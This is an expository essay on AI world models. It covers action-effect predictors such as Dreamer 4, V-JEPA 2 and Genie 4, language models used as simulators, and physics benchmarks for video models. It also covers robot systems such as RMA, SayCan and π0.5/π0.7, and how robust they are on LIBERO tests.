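In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) describes common ground as the overlap between people's models of the world, and claims that language models have no stable representation of it. This is too sweeping, since models can often track facts stated in a conversation, as the experiments on binding showed. They have more trouble with common ground that nobody has stated. A model can guess the missing facts from its training data or generate a question about them, such as where the car is.

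The missing facts can reach a model as text, without a camera or a body. If the prompt includes a reading of "20.7 inches" from a barometer in the hut, a text-only model has the fact it needs about the air pressure. A photograph of the hut's kitchen might not help, because low air pressure is invisible.

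## Training systems to predict the effects of actions

A barometer reading only describes current conditions. To decide how to respond, a system also needs a dynamics model, which predicts what its actions would change. The theorems about general agents suggest that an agent good enough at reaching distant goals has such a model in some form. Several research groups train networks directly to predict the effects of actions instead of relying on a model to emerge.

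### Predict, compare, plan

Many of these systems use roughly the same loop, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, set out compactly. An encoder turns the current camera image *o*ₜ into a list of numbers *z*ₜ, the state. A predictor takes that state and an action *a*ₜ and guesses the next state:

*z*ₜ = enc(*o*ₜ)

*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The system then encodes the image that actually came next, and training reduces the squared distance between guess and result, ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖². To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal as *z*_g and searches for the actions whose predicted final state *ẑ*_H comes closest:

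*a*\* = argmin ‖*ẑ*_H − *z*_g‖²

Suppose a robot has to slide a kettle along a worktop to a burner. The state is a single number, the kettle's position, which is 20 cm, and the burner is at 50 cm. The predictor has learned that a push of strength *a* moves a kettle 10*a* cm. The robot tries four pushes inside the model:

| Push strength | Predicted position | Squared distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
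| 1 | 30 cm | 400 |
| 2 | 40 cm | 100 |
| 4 | 60 cm | 100 |
| 5 | 70 cm | 400 |

It keeps the two best pushes and averages them to get a push of 3, with a predicted position of 50 cm and a distance of 0. It would usually sample more pushes around that value and repeat these steps. Then it makes the push, takes a new picture and plans again.

If the kettle is full, it looks the same from outside, but each push moves it only half as far, so the first push leaves it at 35 cm. A robot that plans from the new picture alone will push with strength 1.5, moving the kettle to 42.5 cm, then with strength 0.75, moving it to 46.25 cm, and so on. The kettle gets very close to the burner even though the robot doesn't represent its weight. A robot that remembered the first push could infer that pushes are having half their usual effect, and get the kettle to the burner on the second try.

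Success at a task like this is therefore weak evidence that a system represents hidden conditions such as mass or friction. Replanning makes up for the missing knowledge, as long as the robot gets a chance to correct its mistakes.

### Dreamer: practising inside the model

Searching for a plan before every action is slow. The Dreamer systems instead train a policy inside the dynamics model, and the policy can then act without searching. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present the latest version, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, including a record of their mouse and keyboard actions. The goal was for the system to dig up a diamond without interacting with the game during training. Experienced players take about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get one.

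Dreamer 4 first learns to compress video frames and to predict the next compressed frame from earlier ones and the actions. It then learns to imitate the players, which gives it a starting policy, and to recognise when a task has succeeded, which gives it a reward *r*. Finally, the policy plays inside the model's own predictions. Leaving out a factor for the end of a game, the value of an imagined sequence is:

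*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)*v*ₜ + λ*R*ₜ₊₁]

Here *v*ₜ is a learned estimate of the rewards to come, and λ sets how much weight the imagined sequence gets relative to that estimate. Training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than estimated and lowers it for those that turn out worse. The discount γ is 0.997 per frame, so at 20 frames a second a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away for almost nothing. A fixed sequence of prompts leads the agent through intermediate tasks, so it doesn't have to look that far ahead.

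Over 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation-only agent built on Google's Gemma 3 made the iron pickaxe in 11%. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found a diamond. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to include Dreamer 4, says that the new model is accurate enough to train policies without mixing in real experience, but runs more slowly than its predecessors.

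Two of the design choices address the problem behind the asthma rule, which was that the records reflected how doctors had acted. In half the training sequences, a player had accomplished a task. Hafner and colleagues excluded these sequences from the dynamics model's training because a model trained mostly on successes learns to predict success. They also withheld the agent's current task from the dynamics model, which might otherwise predict a diamond simply because the agent's task was to find one.

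To test Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside its predictions, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. A few blocks in a row are usually the start of a building, so Oasis was presumably predicting what typically comes next instead of the effect of the player's action.

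Dreamer 4 largely avoided this, but it can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of play. If a player looks away from a chest for longer than that, the model has no record of the chest. Items in a player's inventory also sometimes changed over time.

The model needed surprisingly few examples of actions. By one standard measure, action records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours gave it 85% of the gain in picture accuracy that a full set of records brought. When the records came only from the game's ordinary world, it still got 76% of the gain in two other worlds that looked very different. But its training had included video from those worlds, and in an earlier experiment without such video, its predictions for one of them were poor.

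These results show little about whether the model can learn properties that can't be seen, such as mass and friction, because in Minecraft a block's appearance nearly always reveals how it will behave. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot videos and report accurate physics there, but they give examples rather than a success rate.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

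In 2022, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), in which a system predicts a representation of what will happen rather than every pixel. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a driver passing the tree doesn't need to. The system compares its predicted representation with the representation of what happened, as in the loop above, without generating an image.

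This training can fail if the encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers, which makes every prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a second term to the training objective, which penalises the encoder unless its lists are spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the idea on a large scale. Their encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of hidden patches. They then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two labs that weren't in its training data. For comparison, they tested Octo, a robot policy that imitates demonstrations, which they had fine-tuned on the full collection of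 robot recordings. Each figure averages ten attempts in each lab:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing it requires grasping it, so the tasks probably differed in difficulty or scoring. For the placing tasks, people also gave the model three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. These pictures removed much of the need for long-range planning.

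Predicting representations was much faster than predicting video. In one of the labs, the team also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the same robot. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never placed an object successfully. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, even though it evaluated ten times as many candidates in each round.

Camera position was the hidden condition that caused the most visible trouble. The same arm movement looks different from different angles, and the robot's base was often out of view, so the model couldn't always infer which direction was which. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. In one test, the model's top-rated move was only about half as long as the correct one. Replanning after each move can correct such an error, as with the full kettle.

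A single image rarely shows an object's mass or friction. In the planning formula from Assran and colleagues, each search starts from the current image and gripper position. The formula includes no record of how the object responded to the last push, so the planner could not distinguish a full kettle from an empty one.

Several successors appeared in 2026. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate in grasping with real robots by 20 percentage points over V-JEPA 2-AC. LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million weights, and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Its predictor receives a short history of states, so it could in principle learn from the last push. Maes and colleagues report that they could recover physical quantities from its states using probes, which is useful, although a quantity such as an object's position is already visible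 in the image.

The newest is LeWAM, from October 2026, which learns a dynamics model and a policy together and uses the policy to suggest actions for the model to evaluate. Balestriero (2026) reports that success rose from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs to 89.7% with LeWAM on tasks with a lot of object contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. Friction matters most during contact, so the first result is encouraging, but a system can score well without representing friction if the test objects all slide in much the same way.

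### Worlds to walk through

Google DeepMind's Genie models produce pictures because people are meant to explore them. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* explains that the user presses a button for left, right or forward, and Genie has learned how the world changes in response. The first version, from 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. The videos did not record the players' button presses, so the system had to infer a small set of actions that could account for the changes between frames. Hafner and colleagues write that Genie 3, from 2025, learned from varied real video and games, but that models of its kind still struggle with the precise physics of objects.

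Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) introduced the current version in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. It became available to eligible subscribers three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It adds sound, and users can change the weather or add new characters by typing. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, sessions last about a minute and objects can shift or drift over time.

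Genie 4 works out the course of events together with Google's Gemini models, which interpret the prompts and help keep the scene coherent. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a step-by-step plan, which Genie 4 received as captions while it rendered the scene. A simulated robot that completes its task in such a video is weak evidence that the plan would work, since the captions already specified what the simulator should show.

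One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts asks for a robot arm that drips liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". A film-maker wants a simulator that shows the sparks as requested, but someone checking whether a lab procedure is safe needs one that shows sparks only if the real procedure would produce them.

*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists mistakes that viewers spotted in the launch videos. A castle tower changed from square to round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although the prompt specified that he had none. Popular AI rightly adds that these anecdotes don't prove Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space. But a conventional game engine stores facts such as whether a rider has a helmet or a door is locked until something changes them. Genie 4 evidently can't be relied on to do this,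 even for facts that a user has stated.

### Language models as simulators

A dynamics model can work with text instead of images. If the state is a written description and the action is a typed command, a language model can predict the next description. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in five text-based environments in *From Word to World*. With enough training, the models captured how the environments worked, and they improved predictably as data and model size increased.

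The predictions also helped other agents. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4o did 5.5% better when it could check actions with the model before taking them. Such checks are most valuable before irreversible steps, such as placing an order. In SciWorld, where agents carry out school science experiments, using the model to prepare an agent for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improved results by 15%.

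Li and colleagues found that these benefits depended on how complex the environment was and on what behaviour the training data covered. If every agent in the data boiled water on a working stove, the data would contain nothing about what happens on a broken one, and the model would most likely predict that the water boils there too. As with the taxi networks, recordings of clumsy behaviour can be more useful for training than recordings of experts.

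As with the barometer reading, someone can tell a language model that the kettle is full. The model may also have learned that full kettles are harder to push. But text seldom indicates how many centimetres this particular kettle will slide.

### Testing video models on physics

A generated video can look realistic even when the motion in it is incorrect, so researchers have built tests with known answers. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on simulated clips of balls that rolled steadily, collided or flew in an arc. The generators received the first few frames and produced the rest. Their predictions were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside that range, their errors were around ten times larger, and neither bigger models nor more clips of the same kind helped much.

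The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example, and colour mattered more than shape in determining similarity. A generator that had seen only red balls and blue squares would turn a blue ball into a square. These were small models trained on very narrow data, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that a model can make near-perfect predictions within its training range without having learned a general law.

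The balls' sizes also determined their masses, so the mass was visible. Real objects can look identical and differ in mass. When two balls collide head-on without losing energy, the first ball's new velocity is:

*v*₁′ = [(*m*₁ − *m*₂)*v*₁ + 2*m*₂*v*₂] / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Suppose two objects that look alike approach each other, each at 2 metres per second, and collide elastically. If their masses are equal, each bounces back at 2 metres per second. If the second is three times as heavy, the first bounces back at 4 metres per second and the second stops. A model cannot determine which will happen from a picture taken before the collision, so the best it can do is show a typical outcome. Once it has seen one collision, it has enough information to predict the next one between the same objects. A fair test of whether a model represents mass would therefore show it the first collision and ask it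 to predict the second.

In 2023, Hsiao-Yu Tung and colleagues built a test called Physion++. Each video clip first shows objects moving in ways that reveal a hidden property, such as mass, friction or bounciness, and the model then has to predict what happens next. Models with standard training didn't learn to infer these properties on their own, and people did much better.

Later tests have mostly examined something other than the effects of actions. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested an earlier V-JEPA model on pairs of video clips in which one clip was impossible, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen. On one set of pairs, the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip 98% of the time, while models that predicted pixels performed closer to chance. This supports LeCun's preference for predicting representations rather than pixels. But on IntPhys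 2, a harder set with more realistic scenes released later that year, the leading models performed close to chance, while people were nearly perfect.

Physics-IQ, also from 2025, used real footage of 66 experiments with solids, fluids, light and magnets. A score of 100% represents the level of agreement between two recordings of the same experiment, and all the video generators scored less than a third of that. OpenAI's Sora made the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones but had one of the lowest physics scores, so visual realism is a poor guide to physical accuracy.

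The evidence from 2026 is more limited. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel's error reliably rises at physically implausible events, but its worlds are simple simulations. Popular AI notes that Genie 4's launch examples did not include a repeatable physics benchmark, and suggests running the same collision many times under changed conditions. Until someone runs this test with objects that look alike, there will be little reason to think that interactive video generators represent mass or friction.

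### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his company AMI, and considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. One of his best-known arguments compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by his estimate the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second:

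16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is roughly as much as all the text a large language model learns from, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text provides too little information for learning how the world works.

He also argues that a model that writes one token at a time becomes more likely to make an error as its answer gets longer. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has almost no chance.

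The second argument is weaker. It assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent, but a model that reasons in writing can detect a mistake and go back. The argument also applies to LeCun's own approach. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, list the build-up of errors over long predictions among V-JEPA 2-AC's limits. They address it by having the system observe the world again after each action, which a language model with tools or sensors can also do.

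In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world, generally keep no persistent record of its state, and struggle to plan far ahead. Li and colleagues' results count against the strongest reading of this claim, since their language models learned to predict the consequences of actions well enough to improve other agents' decisions. Many current models also accept images, so an argument about text alone no longer covers them.

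Some of the disagreement is about terminology because, as Mitchell complains, "world model" has no agreed definition. Zidan and colleagues report that researchers in reinforcement learning often mean a learned rule for predicting the next state together with a predictor of rewards, while others mean a general-purpose simulator. Dreamer 4 fits the first definition, and Genie 4 is closer to the second. V-JEPA 2-AC does not fit the first because it predicts no rewards. A language model trained to predict the next state of an online shop could be called a world model with as much justification as any of these systems, so the claim that language models lack world models is too vague to assess until someone specifies what they fail to predict.

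The argument about data is stronger, because people rarely write down things like how far a full kettle slides. But bytes are a crude measure, since much of what the eyes take in is repetitive and text condenses what many people have learned. V-JEPA 2 also trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, yet V-JEPA 2-AC could grasp a box only a quarter of the time. More video alone may not be enough. A toddler also picks things up and feels their weight, which video doesn't record.

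## Robots: learning the situation through sensing and acting

A robot can find out how heavy a kettle is by lifting it. Rodney Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model relies on this kind of contact. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he reasoned that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

His first robot, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If one obstacle was 1 metre ahead and another was 2 metres to the left, the first pushed four times as hard as the second, so the robot would back away and drift a little to the right. The second layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so and added it to these pushes. The third looked for distant places and steered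 towards them, correcting for any detours the lower layers caused.

A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its parts did not send each other messages. One part drove the robot until its arm was in line with a can, and the arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can.

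In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) called Brooks's approach an important advance but objected that the robots respond only to fixed features. The objection applies to Herbert. If someone kept pens in an old soda can, Herbert would presumably try to take it, because nothing in its design distinguishes a pen holder from rubbish. Brooks avoided Dreyfus's regress of contexts by deciding in advance that can-like shapes were what mattered.

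People often told Brooks that some change to a robot's surroundings would make it do the wrong thing. He replied that such cases were often very unlikely in practice, and that handling them would make a robot more complicated and less robust. That is a fair answer for far-fetched cases, but a robot could plausibly come across a can with pens in it.

He was also less opposed to internal models than his slogan suggests. His robot Toto built a map of landmarks as it explored, and a historical review, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later statement that a robot may have "partial models of the world". This leaves open what a partial model should contain.

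### Feeling the ground

Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), lets a four-legged robot adjust its walking to slippery ground or a heavy load within a fraction of a second. It relies on the fact that the same command to a leg produces a different movement on oil than on concrete.

Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator tells the robot the conditions, *e*, as 17 numbers. Three describe the mass of the load and its position, twelve the strength of the motors, one the friction and one the height of the ground. A small network μ compresses them into eight numbers, *z*. The policy π then chooses an action from *z*, the previous action and the robot's current state *x*, which covers its joints, its tilt and which feet are touching the ground:

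*z*ₜ = μ(*e*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

The two networks learn together by trial and reward, so *z* comes to contain whatever about the conditions helps the robot walk.

A real robot has no simulator to tell it the friction. In the second stage, another network, φ, therefore learns to estimate *z* from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

*ẑ*ₜ = φ(*x*ₜ₋₅₀, *a*ₜ₋₅₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

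The simulator still has the true *z*, so training can reduce the squared distance between it and φ's estimate. During training, the simulated robot walks using φ's estimates, which are poor at first, so φ learns from stumbles as well as from good walking, much as training on random routes helped the taxi networks.

Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, with conditions that changed during each walk and sometimes went slightly beyond the training range:

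| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true *z* | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy trained to cope without any *z* | 62.4% |
| Policy that estimates the 17 conditions themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA without φ | 52.1% |

Estimating the actual conditions may have worked so much worse than estimating *z* because different conditions can have the same effect on a leg. Half a second of movement may not be enough to tell a weak motor from a heavy load, for example, but the robot doesn't need to tell them apart if it should respond to both in the same way. The eight numbers are therefore a limited state model that describes the situation only as far as it affects walking.

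The researchers then put the system on a real 12-kilogram robot dog with no camera, without further training. With plastic on its feet, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. In one crossing that the researchers examined closely, two of the eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after it recovered its rhythm, while the surface was still slippery. This fits the memory theorem, under which an agent must remember something that distinguishes two environments if they call for different actions.

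The robot could also carry up to 12 kilograms, although it trained with loads of no more than 6. It managed the steps on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts without having encountered stairs in training. Its main weakness was that it could adjust only after slipping or stumbling, so a sudden drop could make it fall before it adapted. Kumar and colleagues recommend adding vision.

### Weighing what is useful by what is possible

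A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language also needs to know which actions are possible at the moment. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink might recommend a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with a system called SayCan. It gives the language model a list of skills that the robot has already learned and combines two probabilities for each:

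*p*(progress | instruction, state, skill) ∝ *p*(success | state, skill) × *p*(skill | instruction)

The last factor comes from the language model and is the probability that the skill is a sensible next step. The other factor is the chance that the robot would succeed at the skill if it tried now, which a separate network estimates from the camera image. That network learned from attempts that earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward it predicts equals the chance of success.

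Suppose a user asks for an apple and there is none in view. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Skill | Sensible next step | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

With the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up an apple before finding one. SayCan has it find an apple first, then recalculates the scores. Once an apple is in view, picking it up might score 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and become the best choice.

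Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, compared with 67% when it ignored the chance of success. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that tested whether the system considered the current state, for example by starting with the task partly done. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, but only two when it ignored the chance of success. In a real kitchen, it planned 81% of all the instructions correctly and carried out 60%.

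The method accounts only for whether the robot can complete the skill. It wouldn't have helped with the car wash question, because walking 50 metres is possible. The language model would still have had to infer that the car was needed.

### From images and instructions to movements

Unlike SayCan, which could only choose from its list of skills, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) produces the movements itself from camera images and an instruction. An early example was Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, which was trained on images and text from the web and then trained further to output robot movements. The company's Gemini Robotics followed in 2025.

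Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence (not the Shanghai team of the same name). It learned mainly by imitating recordings of robots that people controlled. When it acts, it first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", then produces the next movements:

π(*a*, *ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ̂*) × π(*ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*)

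Here *o* is what the robot observes, *ℓ* is the user's instruction, *ℓ̂* is the subtask and *a* is the movements. The movements depend on the subtask but not directly on the instruction. A user's warning that the blue bowl is cracked can affect how the robot grips the bowl only if the subtask includes that warning.

Black and colleagues tested the model in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each task. It made good progress in all three homes, but the scores included credit for partly completed tasks. For the dishes, the robot got one point for each of four items it picked up and another for each it put in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four but put none in the sink would score 50%.

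A more informative experiment, in mock homes, varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance generally improved with more places. With 104 places, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

The researchers also tested whether the robot followed instructions. They put five objects on a counter and asked for the one furthest away, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. The model picked the right object more often as the number of training places grew, and it improved faster with familiar kinds of object than with unfamiliar ones. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

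*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor of April 2026, which also learned from clumsy and failed attempts. This is normally risky, because a model that imitates failures may learn to fail. The researchers therefore labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, and asked for fast, good, error-free work when they used the model. In a test on folding laundry, adding poorer recordings improved the model when the recordings were labelled, but could make it worse when they were not. Like the asthma records, the recordings were easier to misread without information about the conditions that had produced them.

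In four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen before, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than earlier versions did. Across the experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. It also succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of large arms that had no laundry in their training data. Ten experienced human operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

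Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be sure a task is new, because such a large dataset may contain something similar under another label. Some new tasks were also too long for the model to do from a single request. For example, it needed a person to talk it through the steps of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer.

### Moving the camera and the cup

Many researchers compare vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, where scores above 90% are common. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that such scores "largely reflect rote memorization of fixed mappings" from the training data. It therefore tests models after changing the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), a model makes 200 attempts for each kind of change in each of four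 groups of tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) makes seven kinds of change, including to the camera and the robot's starting pose. It tested OpenVLA, an early open model, and a retrained version called OpenVLA-OFT. A newer system, which *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced in October, took the same test. These are their success rates for six of the changes:

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
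| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 96.2% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 58.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% |

According to *RoboSeed* (2026), another model, ABot-M0, succeeded in 96.75% of the standard LIBERO tests and, without further training, in 80.03% of the altered ones. Its success rate was 94.92% with changed lighting, but only 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% with a different starting pose. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved.

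Two policies could both pass the standard test even if one recognises the scene and replays a memorised movement, while the other finds the cup and reaches for it. The first policy can still succeed under new lighting if it recognises the scene, because the same movement still works. But if someone moves the cup, it will reach for where the cup used to be.

OpenVLA-OFT's scores fit this picture to some extent, since it performed well under changes in lighting and background. OpenVLA's problem seems more basic. It mostly failed even when only the lighting changed, so it probably depended on the exact appearance of the scene.

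A large drop doesn't prove that a policy replays memorised movements, though. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) points out that moving the camera or the robot's starting pose changes the relation between what the robot sees and how it has to move. A policy that looks for the cup could find it in the image and still reach the wrong way, as V-JEPA 2-AC tended to do when its camera was in an awkward place. A policy that only replayed movements would fail almost every time an object moved far enough, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 74% of the altered layouts. *RoboSeed* adds that some changes are harder than others, so comparing them can't establish the cause of a drop. Recording where the arm goes when it misses would be more informative.

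*Libra-VLA* (2026) explains that LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "pick up" with "grasp". A policy that ignored the instructions entirely would score the same after the rewording, so a steady score does not show that the policy understands them.

OpenVLA-OFT's results suggest that a robot model's success can depend on whether it can recognise the task from the picture. In Goal, one of the LIBERO benchmark's four groups of tasks, every task starts from the same scene, so only the instruction indicates what to do. When the instructions were reworded, the model's success rate was 53.2% in Goal, compared with 80.5% to 99.0% in the other three groups. In those groups, the model could often have recognised the task from the picture without relying on the instruction.

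A better test changes what the robot should do while keeping the scene the same, as the paired car wash questions did. Ai and colleagues ran such a test with table clearing. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much more reliably than its predecessors, which tended to repeat the arrangement from training. When told to move food from a microwave to a fridge, after training only on the opposite, π0.7 needed pictures of the goal generated by a second model.

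Scores on LIBERO-Plus also depend on a model's training data. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes the official procedure, in which models train only on the standard tasks. But LIBERO-Plus comes with its own set of 14,347 recorded episodes, and a model trained on those could do well because the changes were already familiar.

### Is it the body that helps?

The robots that failed these tests had simulated arms and cameras, so having a body doesn't guarantee that a system takes account of its situation. Learning doesn't seem to require a physical body either. Kumar and colleagues' robot dog learned to deal with friction entirely in simulation, and π0.7 folded shirts with arms it had not been trained to fold with.

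Varied data seems to matter more. In the first phase of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robots and the web. Versions that learned only from the mobile robots did much worse, even when their training data came from the test homes. For π0.7, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

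This evidence comes from the company that makes the models, and "varied" is hard to define precisely. But it is consistent with the taxi and Othello results, in which networks trained on a wider range of cases learned better models.

A body can add information about the present. The robot dog could learn from half a second of slipping that there was oil under its feet that afternoon, which it couldn't have learned from any amount of training data. But the policy has to use that information. Black and colleagues say that π0.5 takes in relatively little context and would benefit from more memory. A robot that forgets how the kettle responded to the last push can't use that response to work out that the kettle is full.

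In the mountain hut, a robot arm wouldn't feel the low air pressure either. But it could poke the potatoes with a fork and leave them on the stove if they were still hard. The potatoes would turn out well even if the robot had no representation of altitude. Brooks's approach works best in cases like this, where undercooked potatoes can simply be cooked longer. It works less well when a mistake can't be undone, as when a robot discovers that a shelf is weak by putting plates on it and they break.
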